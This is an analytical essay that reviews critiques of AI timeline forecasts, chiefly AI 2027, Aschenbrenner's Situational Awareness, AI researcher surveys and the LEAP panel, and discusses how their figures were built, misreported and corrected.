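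In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that events were moving somewhat more slowly than in the scenario and that his timeline was now around 2030, with a lot of uncertainty. In *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus took a remark of this kind as an official retreat. He added that Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, was angry at having been misled. The Guardian later ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity".

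The forecasts had moved later, but newspapers exaggerated the delay by confusing the mode with the median. Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to the start of 2035. Some articles also attributed to Kokotajlo a date that the project's new website had calculated from Lifland's inputs, although the site labeled the inputs as Lifland's. The AI Futures Project accepted some of the blame because it had not displayed its old medians or its new mode very prominently, and it changed the site's default to Kokotajlo's inputs.

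Marcus wrote that Kokotajlo now agreed with him that AGI would probably not arrive this decade. This was narrowly correct until April 2026, when Kokotajlo's median moved to about July 2029. Marcus also declared that AGI was not going to arrive in President Trump's second term, which ends in January 2029, "and never was." Kokotajlo's revision did not support that much certainty, because a median of 2030 still leaves a substantial chance of an earlier date.

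Marcus had made a better version of this complaint in mid-2025, in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*. He pointed out that all the forecasters in AI 2027's appendix allowed for superhuman coding to arrive much later, possibly after 2050, and that only one gave it a 50% chance by 2027. He thought the appendix was thoughtful but the story hid its uncertainty. He had read the graph correctly, and many people who read only the story must have missed that uncertainty. A note added to the AI 2027 website on 22 November 2025 explained that 2027 had been the authors' most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

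### The growth graph

One of the story's side notes explains why the authors expected a superhuman coder in early 2027. It originally included a graph of METR's time horizons for past models, with a green curve that ran through them and rose steeply. titotal, whose critique had exposed the bug in the timelines model, compared this graph with the data and the code.

The last point on the graph wrongly gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet an 80% horizon of 30 minutes, when METR had measured 15. The graph also left out the two earliest models, GPT-2 and GPT-3. The authors told titotal that such short horizons meant little. He answered that GPT-3's two seconds could hardly be meaningless if GPT-3.5's eight seconds were worth plotting, and that including the missing points made the curve fit less well. The caption described each doubling of the horizon as 15% easier than the last, but the model used 10%.

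titotal's main finding was that the model had not produced the curve at all. No part of the published code generated it, and it matched neither forecaster's median run. Lifland confirmed that it was only meant to give a rough sense of the forecast. He had planned to replace it with a real run of the model but ran out of time before publication. Meanwhile Alexander and Kokotajlo had plotted newly released models against the curve and described the results as consistent with their prediction, though Kokotajlo stressed that it was much too early to tell.

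Months later, the authors found that the curve did not match its caption. They had meant each doubling of the horizon to take 15% less time than the one before, but their code applied the 15% reduction to each doubling of the horizon's logarithm. For example, with horizons in seconds and logarithms to base two, going from 32 seconds to 17 minutes raises the logarithm from 5 to 10. The code counted this as one doubling, although the horizon had doubled five times. The resulting curve climbed too fast in 2025 and rejoined the intended one around the start of 2027.

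The authors apologised for the bug, but argued that the wrong curve had made their case look weaker than it was. The curve rose too steeply in 2025, so new AI models fell further below it than below a real run of the forecasting model. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) supports this argument. By the end of 2025, the 80% horizon had grown at 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, but at 1.04 times the pace of a typical run in which the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027.

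So the argument is correct, but it doesn't answer titotal's complaint. Readers were judging the forecast by a curve that didn't represent it, and nobody knew at the time in which direction the curve was wrong. The first few new models couldn't have settled much either. GPT-5, released in August 2025, had an 80% horizon of 26 minutes. Measured from the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February, this gives a doubling time of about seven months, which matches METR's long-run trend. Measured from April, when the simulations began, the doubling time is a little over five months, much closer to the faster trend that the authors favoured.

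The authors made these changes in response to titotal and to the news coverage:

| Problem | Change to the website |
|---|---|
| Wrong value for Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Corrected to 15 minutes by July 2025 |
| Curve not produced by the model | New graph with real model runs next to the old curve, and a note about the edit |
| Readers took 2027 as a firm prediction | Note about the mode and the medians |
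| Timelines forecast looked more rigorous than it was | Disclaimer that it relies substantially on intuitive judgement |
| "Exponential" runs grew faster than exponentially once AI sped up research | Explanation that the label ignores this speedup |
| Forecast extended the current doubling time into the future without making this clear | Explicit statement of the assumption |
| The two forecasting methods defined time horizons differently | Explanation of the difference |

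None of these edits changed a forecast date, but they mattered because most readers would never run the code and could judge the forecast only by its text and graphs.

### Objections to the plot

Marcus called *AI 2027* "a work of fiction, not a work of science", but he also made predictions that we can now check. He doubted that AI would be great at helping with AI research by the end of 2025, as it is in the story. The authors' own grading largely supports him, since they found that AI helped a lot with coding but much less with the rest of research. He also expected AI agents like those in the story to remain demos that still needed debugging "for years". That prediction failed quickly, as Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, reached annualised revenue of more than $2.5 billion in early February 2026, nine months after its release, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines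 Update* (2026).

Marcus's best-known argument is that every step in the scenario has to happen. He supposes that it needs eight independent developments, gives each a 5% chance, and multiplies them to get about one in 26 billion. The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends heavily on the 5% figure, for which he gives no evidence. At 50% each the result is one in 256, and at 80% it is about one in six. The steps also aren't independent, because if AI does automate AI research, several of the later developments become much more likely. And the calculation covers only one exact route to disaster, while an estimate of how dangerous AI is has to include all of them. Marcus himself writes that if one of the steps is late, the timeline moves back, which is a much weaker claim than that the scenario has almost no chance of happening.

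Steve Newman, a software entrepreneur, found a more useful way to test whether everything has to go right for the forecast to hold. The forecast estimated that reaching full superintelligence would take about a hundred years without AI's help and about one year with it. Newman noted that this requires AI to speed up research roughly 250-fold. Under Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, if some share of the work cannot be sped up, the total speedup cannot exceed one divided by that share. A 250-fold speedup is therefore impossible if even 0.4% of the work stays at its old pace, and Newman expected at least one such bottleneck.

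The authors endorsed a reply from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. He argued that once AI is better than the best human researchers at everything, no task has to wait for a person. He accepted that a shortage of compute for experiments could be a serious bottleneck, but argued that much better researchers could get perhaps 100 times as much out of the same experiments. He extrapolated that figure from a guess that the best employees of AI companies use compute about ten times as well as the median one. His reply greatly weakens the first half of Newman's objection but leaves the second half open.

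The authors' views have since moved somewhat closer to Newman's. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project changed its model to include the time it takes to train a new AI before a software improvement takes effect, which makes the fastest takeoffs less likely. Brendan Halstead, one of the forecasters, also gives a 25% chance that unknown bottlenecks will lengthen the step from automated coding to AGI to at least six months. The authors don't attribute either change to Newman.

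Some of the most accurate objections concerned politics and business. Max Harms, who works on AI safety and mostly liked the scenario, doubted that one American company would pull ahead and that China would "wake up" and make a national effort to catch up. The authors replied that most industries have a technological leader. In the scenario, OpenBrain's rivals are three to nine months behind, but in February 2026 the authors put the real gap between the top American companies at zero to two months. In August they conceded that China did not seem to have woken up. Harms has been right on both points so far, and neither depended on disagreeing about how fast AI improves.

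Marcus also complained that the story never explains how each AI leads to the next. OpenBrain's second major AI improves by training on huge amounts of synthetic data, which is data generated by other AIs. Marcus objected that this works for mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answers, but that nobody knows how to produce reliable synthetic data about a war or a new tariff. He was right about the situation at the time, and the models' weakness on METR's new judgement tasks suggests that progress is still uneven across fields. This is a reason to expect slower progress in some fields, but it is a weaker objection to a forecast about coding, because a computer can often test whether code works.

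A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum criticized the same part of the story by checking its citations. In AI 2027, OpenBrain is getting huge returns by early 2027 from a method called iterated distillation and amplification. An AI spends extra time and copies of itself on a hard problem, and developers then train a new AI to reach the same answer faster. AI 2027 mentions earlier "minor successes" in self-improvement for general intelligence and links to a research paper. The critic found that the paper describes an experiment on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a small network. The paper explicitly leaves any convincing demonstration on complex real-world tasks to future work.

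The critic is right about this link. The paper describes where the method came from, but it is not evidence that the method had improved anything like general intelligence. The critic also accused the forecasters of misrepresenting their sources in "every relevant instance", which one example can't establish. The error has no effect on the forecast date, because the timelines model doesn't use the paper. Still, it shows a risk of the format, since a link in the middle of a story can make an invented event of 2027 look as well supported as a report of something that has already happened.

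Marcus charges that the scenario amounts to marketing for AI companies. He accepts that its authors want to slow the race down, but argues that stories of imminent superintelligence help companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic raise money and encourage hawks in Washington and Beijing. This is a claim about the scenario's effects, and it could be true or false whether or not the scenario's dates turn out to be right. The authors have not campaigned for the companies' freedom to race. The AI Futures Project published proposals in August 2026 for regulating the pace of American AI development, and Kokotajlo testified to a Senate subcommittee the following month. Good intentions don't rule out the effect Marcus describes, but he offers no measurement of it.

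The authors also invited sceptics to bet against them, which turns an objection into a testable prediction. Diego Basch bet $100 at even odds that no AI will meet their definition of a superhuman coder by the end of 2028. As of December 2026, the bet is open.

### How the story compares with events

In February 2026 the authors graded AI 2027's predictions for 2025. For each quantity, they divided the actual progress since publication by the progress predicted in the scenario. The software engineering prediction was the furthest off. AI 2027 predicted that the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real bugs, would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It rose to only 74.5%, less than a fifth of the predicted gain. OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, but its valuation took about four months longer than predicted to reach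 $500 billion.

The authors concluded that events were moving at about 65% of the story's pace. They averaged the predictions within each category before combining the categories, because seven of the fifteen predictions were about compute, which was mostly on schedule. A plain average of all fifteen gives 75%, and the median is 84%. The authors chose the less flattering method and published the underlying figures. However, they made the predictions in April 2025, and forecasting only the next few months is a fairly easy test.

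Other forecasters also expected too high a score on SWE-bench Verified and too little revenue for AI companies. In a survey of forecasts for 2025 that Epoch AI helped to analyse, participants predicted a score of 88% by the end of the year, but the actual score was 81%. They underestimated the combined revenue of the leading AI companies by about half.

The scenario matched events more closely in 2026. In August the authors estimated that real progress was running at 70 to 90% of the scenario's pace, and they judged its section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", to have been very accurate. Part of the improvement could come from a change in which predictions they counted. They dropped those for mid-2025 benchmarks, including one for SWE-bench that had been far off. They also dropped the compute predictions for late 2025, which had mostly been accurate, so it is not obvious whether the change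 raised or lowered the overall estimate.

Their biggest numerical error was predicting that 4% of Americans would name AI as the country's most important problem in a 2027 Gallup poll. They defended this prediction in 2025 against a critic who expected more alarm. By August 2026, the share giving that answer had not moved towards 4%. They now wonder whether they picked a poor measure, since AI seems much more prominent than it was a year earlier.

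The speedup that AI gives to AI research matters most to the plot. In the story it reaches 1.9-fold by the end of 2026. METR's October assessment of Anthropic implied about 1.7-fold, which is close, though it covers only one company. Time horizons are somewhat further behind. A model run that matches the story's pace has an 80% horizon of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. Ramez Naam cites a converted figure of 26.7 hours for early September. If that keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be about 58 hours at the end of December, roughly four months behind the story.

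The authors revised their own medians for AGI repeatedly while these results came in:

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| July and August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About July 2029 | About mid-2033 |
| August 2026 | Slightly earlier | Slightly earlier |

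The newspaper stories about a postponed apocalypse therefore appeared almost exactly when the forecasts stopped moving later. Over a longer period, the dates had mostly moved earlier. Kokotajlo's median was roughly 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020, and Lifland's was 2060 in 2021.

The April 2026 revision came more from new measurements than from critics. METR had released its larger task suite and results for new models such as Claude Opus 4.6, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. He also lowered the time horizon he thought an automated coder would need from three years to one, because Opus 4.6 had impressed him. This second change was a judgement, and at four months per doubling it accounts for about six months of the roughly year-and-a-half shift in his median for automated coding.

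Since August 2026, the authors have also all assumed that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. Only some of them had assumed this before. A forecast that leaves out possible delays should come out earlier than one that includes them, so readers can't treat the whole difference between the January and August forecasts as a change of mind about the technology.

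In November 2026, nineteen months after publication, the project moved its dates earlier again and forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The story places this milestone in September of that year, so the new forecast was close to the original schedule, which the authors had moved away from over most of 2025.

### *Situational Awareness* and the limits of energy and data

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, had published a similar forecast in June 2024. His essay *Situational Awareness* follows a single path in the same way, though without characters. It forecasts AGI by about 2027, superintelligence soon afterwards and a US government project to take charge of it. He arrived at 2027 by extending the trends in training compute and algorithmic efficiency, which were each improving about threefold a year, so effective compute was growing about tenfold. He expected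 further gains from what he called "unhobbling", such as turning chatbots into agents that can use a computer. His growth rate was close to the later measurements of 11- or 12-fold, so he avoided the error that had made the dates in Cotra's bio anchors forecast too late.

*Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard* (2026) grades eight of the main predictions in Aschenbrenner's essay against the evidence of mid-2026. It rates three as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge, and one, that openly available models would fade, as clearly wrong. That error also weakens the essay's national security argument, which depends on America keeping its best methods secret. If anyone can download a model that is only some months behind, secrecy gives America much less time. The scorecard also states what evidence would reverse each verdict, which makes it easier to check than most reviews of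 this kind.

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder had a different objection. She thought Aschenbrenner was right about AI's potential but badly underestimated how soon energy and data would run short. His forecast was specific enough to dispute. He expected the largest training cluster's power use to grow tenfold every two years, from about one gigawatt in 2026 to ten in 2028 and 100 in 2030, more than a fifth of US electricity production.

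Energy has not stopped the growth so far. Epoch AI puts growth in new computing capacity at 2.5-fold a year, or about sixfold every two years, compared with Aschenbrenner's tenfold. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because his is for a single cluster and Epoch AI's covers the whole world. But if the largest clusters also grew 2.5-fold a year from 2026, they would be about 39 times as big by 2030, instead of the 100 times his rate implies. Hossenfelder's objection therefore looks premature for 2026 but reasonable for 2030, when Aschenbrenner's numbers become extreme.

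Modest cost increases matter much less than a physical shortage. The writer Azeem Azhar calculated in 2025 that American tariffs could make an advanced data centre 15 to 17% more expensive, and suggested this might disrupt the *AI 2027* timeline. Its authors replied that the compute used for the largest AIs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 17% loss of compute sets the trend back by about seven weeks.

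The record of individual training runs is more favourable to the sceptics. In February 2026 the AI Futures Project estimated that no leading company had done a substantially larger run than GPT-4.5's, though this was very uncertain because companies reveal so little. A forecaster who relied only on the size of training runs would have expected progress to slow. But AI capabilities kept improving in the year after GPT-4.5's release, with METR's time horizons growing quickly throughout.

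A general shortage of data has not halted progress either, but a narrower version of the objection remains plausible. The host of the YouTube channel AI Explained argued in 2025 that AI would soon do superbly on public tests and still have odd weaknesses, because some knowledge exists only in the heads of top researchers or in the files of specialist companies, who have strong reasons to keep it private. Marcus's point about synthetic data is similar, and the models' poor results on METR's judgement tasks fit both arguments. In its model, the AI Futures Project assumes that progress on data keeps pace with progress on algorithms. Lifland doubts that it always will, and in August 2026 he gave this as one of his reasons for expecting automated coding somewhat later than the model's forecast.

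## Surveys of AI experts

The forecasts behind *AI 2027* depend on the judgement of a handful of people, while surveys collect the views of hundreds or thousands of AI researchers. Newspapers often report the survey results as what "the experts" believe. Critics have mostly objected that the organisers asked the wrong people or heard back from too few of them, and they were right about one early survey. The bigger problem is that small changes to a question can move the answer by decades. The organisers themselves found most of the evidence for this.

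### From answers to a forecast

A survey can go wrong at several points. The organisers choose whom to invite, and only some of those people reply. The wording of the question affects their answers. The organisers then combine the answers into one number, which journalists usually quote without the question.

AI Impacts, which runs the best-known surveys, asks each researcher for three estimates, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. It fits a smooth curve to each person's estimates, averages the curves and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%. The result may not match anyone's view. If half the researchers were certain that a milestone would arrive by 2035 and the other half gave it no chance before 2100, the average would stay at 50% for 65 years. Scott Alexander noticed a disagreement almost this wide in the 2016 survey. Several experts were practically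 certain of human-level AI by 2035, while others gave it at most a 20% chance by 2100. He concluded on his blog Slate Star Codex that AI researchers "are really unsure".

The kind of average matters too. In an earlier survey by the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, the median date for human-level AI was 2040 but the mean was 2081, because a few people named years in the very distant future. Such choices are difficult enough that AI Impacts published a whole report about them, by Adamczewski (2024), *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*

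### Etzioni against Bostrom

Müller and Bostrom ran their survey in 2012 and 2013, and Bostrom used the results in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. By "high-level machine intelligence" they meant AI able to do most human jobs as well as an ordinary person or better. They asked when it would arrive and how likely it was to be good or bad for humanity in the long run. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, break the answers down by group:

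| Group | Replies | Median year for a 50% chance | Average probability of a bad or extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 2048 | 35% |
| Oxford conferences on artificial general intelligence | 72 of 111 | 2040 | 36% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 26 of 250 | 2050 | 19% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 2050 | 21% |
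| All groups | 170 of 549 | 2040 | 31% |

Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for AI, objected to this sample in *MIT Technology Review* in September 2016. The table supports his objection. About two thirds of the replies came from people who had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted. The Oxford conferences supplied 42% of the replies and pulled the overall median down to 2040, while the other groups' medians were 2048 or 2050. The effect on the risk figures was larger. All respondents together gave an "existential catastrophe" an average probability of 18%, but the most cited authors gave it 8%.

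However, the sample also drew on sceptics, since many people at the philosophy conference doubted that AI would progress easily. One of its keynote speakers, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, refused to answer the questionnaire, calling it biased and a waste of time. Müller and Bostrom worried that other sceptics had not responded for the same reason, so they pressed 28 people who hadn't replied. Only three then responded, which is too few to draw any conclusions from.

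Etzioni also ran his own poll in March 2016. The AAAI, the main US-based AI society, sent his single question to 193 of its fellows, whom it had honoured for major contributions to the field. He asked when we would achieve superintelligence, which Bostrom had defined as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". Eighty fellows replied, or 41%. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* reports that nobody chose the next 10 years, 7.5% chose 10 to 25 years, 67.5% more than 25 years and 25% never. Etzioni described 25 years as beyond the foreseeable horizon and wrote in his article that few experts considered AI a threat to humanity.

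That conclusion doesn't follow, as the political scientist Allan Dafoe and the computer scientist Stuart Russell pointed out in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Etzioni had not asked anybody about a threat, and Russell, one of the best-known researchers warning about the risk, had himself chosen "more than 25 years" in the poll. Dafoe and Russell also argued that the two surveys agreed about dates, and the figures support this. The most cited authors in the earlier survey gave human-level AI an even chance by 2050, and superintelligence an even chance within 30 years after that. Anyone with those views would have chosen "more than 25 years" in 2016, which meant after 2041.

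Dafoe and Russell wrote that Bostrom had surveyed the 100 most cited researchers, and that more than half of the respondents saw at least a 15% chance of a bad outcome. They did not mention that only 29 of the 100 had replied, so "more than half" could mean as few as 15 people. Etzioni's survey had a better sample than Bostrom's, but its question was worse. He apologised for quoting an anonymous AAAI fellow who compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he didn't withdraw his conclusion.

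### Who answers the AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts avoids hand-picked groups by writing to everyone it can reach who recently published at leading AI conferences. Katja Grace has led these surveys, which began in 2016. In 2022, 738 researchers responded, or 17% of those contacted. In 2023, 2,778 responded, or 15%. The median respondent in 2023 gave a 5% chance that human-level AI would turn out extremely badly, "e.g. human extinction". That median has not changed since 2016.

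One popular objection to the 2022 survey misunderstands how it was run. People often cited the survey as showing that half of AI researchers saw at least a 10% chance of AI wiping out humanity. Sundin replied, in *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk*, that only 4% had answered the question. The 162 people who answered were about 4% of everyone invited, but AI Impacts had shown that version of the question to a random fraction of respondents so that it could compare several wordings without making the survey too long. Asking a random fraction makes the result noisier but doesn't bias it, and the relevant response rate is 17%. When AI Impacts put the same question to 661 people in 2023, 51% of them again gave at least 10%. With three other wordings the share was 47%, 41% and 38%, so the popular claim used the wording that produced the highest share.

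The criticism that too few researchers responded deserves more attention. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, which Grace wrote in October 2025 to answer critics, says that a 15% response rate is normal or even high for such a large survey. That is true, but a survey with a normal response rate can still be biased. In 2023, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. If researchers with that view were just 1.4 times as likely to reply as their colleagues, they would make up slightly less than half of everyone invited, and the true median would be below 5%. But 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance. For the true share to be only 10%, these people would have to be more than five times as likely to reply. A small difference in response rates could therefore change the median, but only a very large one could mean that concern about extreme outcomes is rare among researchers.

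AI Impacts has looked for such an effect in several ways. Its invitation describes the topic only as the future of AI progress, and it paid respondents $50 so that people with no special interest would take part. About 15% of the people who opened the 2023 survey left without answering anything, but 95% of those who answered at least one question finished, so hardly anyone quit when they reached the questions about extinction. The most useful check covers respondents who said they had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or a similar disaster was also 5%. Committed campaigners therefore can't be producing the result, although worried people in general may still reply a little more often.

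The group also looked up details of people who hadn't replied. Women took part at about two thirds of the average rate, and they expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad. Researchers who had taken their first degree in Asia took part at 84% of the average rate. They expected human-level AI sooner and gave higher probabilities of extinction, so correcting for their lower participation would make the results slightly more alarming. In 2024 AI Impacts added a link where people could explain why they were declining. Twelve people did so, and two of them said they didn't want to help draw attention to long-term risks or to the case for slowing AI down. These answers show that some people decline because of their opinions, but they can't be used to estimate how many.

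Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, read the 2023 questions and declined to take part because he thought they took the viewpoint of "AI doomers". He objected that respondents had to assume, for some questions, that human-level AI will one day exist. He was right about the question on good and bad outcomes. But AI Impacts also asked about extinction in three ways that did not include this assumption, and the medians were 5% or 10%, so removing it would not have made the results reassuring.

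Margaret Mitchell, the chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation to the survey and suspected that other busy senior researchers did too, leaving it to junior ones. But Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that seniority made little difference to the estimates of extremely bad outcomes. Mitchell also pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. This is a real gap, and nobody knows how researchers at those conferences would have answered.

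### What a 5% chance of extinction means

Headlines about the survey were less accurate than the survey itself. Gizmodo reported in January 2024 that leading AI scientists put the chance of AI escaping human control and destroying humanity at 5%. That was the median answer, not a figure the scientists had agreed on, and the mean was 9%.

The questions also covered more than extinction. Three of them asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", and the fourth asked about outcomes as bad as extinction. Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher who took part and regretted it, complained that the survey didn't specify how AI would cause a disaster. Grace concedes that she can't tell how much of the 5% refers to everybody dying, and sees some evidence that it is only a small part. The headlines therefore misreported what the researchers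 had estimated, and the survey's wording made that mistake easy to make.

A 2025 survey by Cian O'Donovan and colleagues, which attracted the opposite kind of headlines, asked AI researchers what one thing worried them most about AI. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presents the answer as a corrective to media hype, because only 3% named existential risk, compared with 11% for malicious use and 9% for misinformation. But a researcher can think that AI has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe and still worry more about something that is already happening. AI Impacts' own respondents worried most about misinformation, which 86% called a substantial or extreme concern. O'Donovan and colleagues repeated Etzioni's mistake of using the answer to one question to refute the answer to another. Their response rate was also only 4%.

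### All tasks and all occupations

Grace and her colleagues themselves reported the worst problem in the AI Impacts surveys. They asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every occupation. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so the second milestone should arrive no later than the first. But in 2023 respondents gave the first an even chance of arriving by 2047 and the second an even chance of arriving by 2116.

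Earlier surveys also found large gaps, of 75 years in 2016 and 104 years in 2022, compared with 69 years here. Grace and colleagues say they don't know the reason, but they mention two differences between the questions. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about occupations, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and then name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about specific jobs may have reminded them of obstacles that they didn't consider when asked about "every task".

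Forecasts also depend on whether respondents are asked for a year or a probability. AI Impacts asked half the respondents for the year by which a milestone would have a given probability, and the other half for its probability by a given year. The first form put a 50% chance of machines doing all tasks 17 years away, and the second put it 34 years away. AI Impacts also asked researchers how far their own area had come towards human level since they entered it, which gives another date if progress continues at the same rate.

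| What AI Impacts asked in 2023 | Year implied |
|---|---|
| All tasks, respondents name the year | 2040 |
| Progress so far in the respondent's own area | 2042 |
| All tasks, both forms combined | 2047 |
| All tasks, respondents name the probability | 2057 |
| All occupations | 2116 |

Quoting 2047 alone leaves out the other answers that the same group of researchers gave to nearly the same question. The differences among those answers are strong evidence against relying on expert timelines, because they show that most respondents had no settled view. They don't show that the dates are too early. Grace herself describes the forecasts as rough estimates.

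The later surveys did more to fix problems with sampling than with wording. Between its 2022 and 2023 surveys, AI Impacts went from recruiting at two publication venues to six and nearly quadrupled the number of respondents, partly in response to complaints about sample size. Researchers from the new venues gave much the same answers as the rest. The predicted date for AI to be able to do all tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for all occupations 48 years earlier, while the dates for 32 specific tasks moved only one year earlier on average. Much happened in AI that year, but the gap between these shifts suggests that the more distant dates depend on the general mood among researchers. AI Impacts kept the questions about all tasks and all occupations so that it could compare results over time. It ran another survey in 2024, and in October 2025 it still described the results as coming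 soon.

### The share that became a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute set up its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) in June 2025 to ask more precise questions and score the forecasts. The panel has 339 experts, and the institute also asks superforecasters and the public the same questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 10 November 2025) contrasted the panel's caution with the bold predictions of AI company leaders.

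The problematic figure concerned AI progress in general. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for the end of 2030. In the rapid one, AI outperforms any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. The report said the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance. But the institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened.

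Yarrow Bouchard, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum and doubts that human-level AI is near, noticed the discrepancy. In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), Bouchard quoted the real question on 14 November and explained on 20 November why the answer was not a probability. Someone who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may think the candidate is 90% likely to win. Similarly, the share of panellists who choose "rapid" is different from the chance of rapid progress.

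The numbers can be far apart. Suppose an expert believes that 90% of panellists would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid, and that 20% would choose it even if it weren't. If she gives rapid progress a 23% chance, the share she should expect is

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.36, or 36%

An expert with the same opinion of the panel who predicted a share of 23% would think rapid progress had only about a 4% chance. The predicted share equals the probability only if the expert expects the panel to be unanimous and correct. An expert who expects a few panelists to be wrong and predicts a share of 23% would put the chance of rapid progress below 23%, so the published wording probably overstated how likely a careful respondent thought rapid progress was.

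*Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by titotal, takes up Bouchard's argument with the institute. It points out that the question, with its scenarios, ran to three and a half pages and did not remind readers at the end what they had to estimate. One superforecaster admitted misreading it. The report's own footnote described yet another question, about the probability that panellists would choose each scenario. Since the report itself mixed up these questions, many respondents probably did too, and nobody can now tell what they meant by 23%.

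Bouchard found the error, and titotal persuaded the institute to correct it. By 2 December 2025 the institute had changed the wording in the report and in its announcement on the forum. The figure is still 23%, but the report now says that this is the share of panellists the average expert thinks will choose the rapid scenario. The institute had accepted another of Bouchard's points almost at once, that the report should describe each scenario as the best match of the three and not as a literal prediction.

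Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, defended the unusual question. He said that people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but the institute can count the panel's votes and score everyone's forecast. He also argued that the error had little effect on the report's five main findings, each of which had other support. titotal accepted this, since the problem affected one of 18 questions, but that question was the closest to what most readers wanted to know. Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees* reported the answer as the odds experts gave to rapid progress, and copies of the report with the old wording are still online.

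Bouchard originally complained that even the slow scenario assumed too much progress. It includes AI that can handle about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person eight hours, as well as household robots that can make coffee and load a dishwasher. Bouchard put the chance of all this by the end of 2030 at well under one in 1,000, and worried that calling it "slow" would push respondents towards faster forecasts. One of the report's authors replied that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already happened. Since then, the best models have begun to finish software tasks that take people about a week, so the programming part no longer looks ambitious. Bouchard may still be right about the scenario as a whole because it also requires the robots. The worry about the label is reasonable either way, and the institute could test it by giving some respondents a scenario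 in which AI hardly improves at all.

A similar problem arose with the institute's February 2026 blog post, which called superforecasters the "most bullish" group about AI forecasting because their median date for AI beating them on the institute's own benchmark was 2028, compared with 2030 for the experts. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* objected that many of the same superforecasters had said such a win would not mean much. The benchmark compares AI with human forecasts from 2024 and contains many questions about weather, sport and finance, where access to data helps a lot. Good Judgment has an interest in the matter because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the full report did contain these caveats and the blog post left them out.

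The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (June 2026) describes a later round in which the institute asked panellists when they expected the rapid scenario to arrive. That question is much closer to the direct one titotal had recommended. A vote due at the end of 2030 will settle the original question.

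## Probabilities of catastrophe, and the sceptics' own record

The probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, often called "p(doom)", is among the most quoted AI forecasts and the hardest to check. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist because her estimate was only 15%. Critics have found real weaknesses in how people estimate this probability. But many sceptics have also forecast AI progress, and so far they have mostly underestimated it.

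### The case against using the numbers

In 2024 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should not base policy on probabilities of AI catastrophe. *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* considers what could justify such a probability to a sceptic. Most risk estimates come from counting similar past cases, known as a reference class. A car insurer, for example, looks at drivers in the same city, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. For extinction by AI, people have tried animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents. None of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

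Even plentiful data may not make an extinction estimate reliable. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal uses a catalogue of more than 13,000 terrorist attacks, whose death tolls follow a clear statistical pattern. Extending that pattern to an attack that kills everyone gives a 3 in a billion chance of extinction by terrorism in the next 50 years. If the trend line bent very slightly downwards beyond the data, the estimate would be at least 1,000 times lower.

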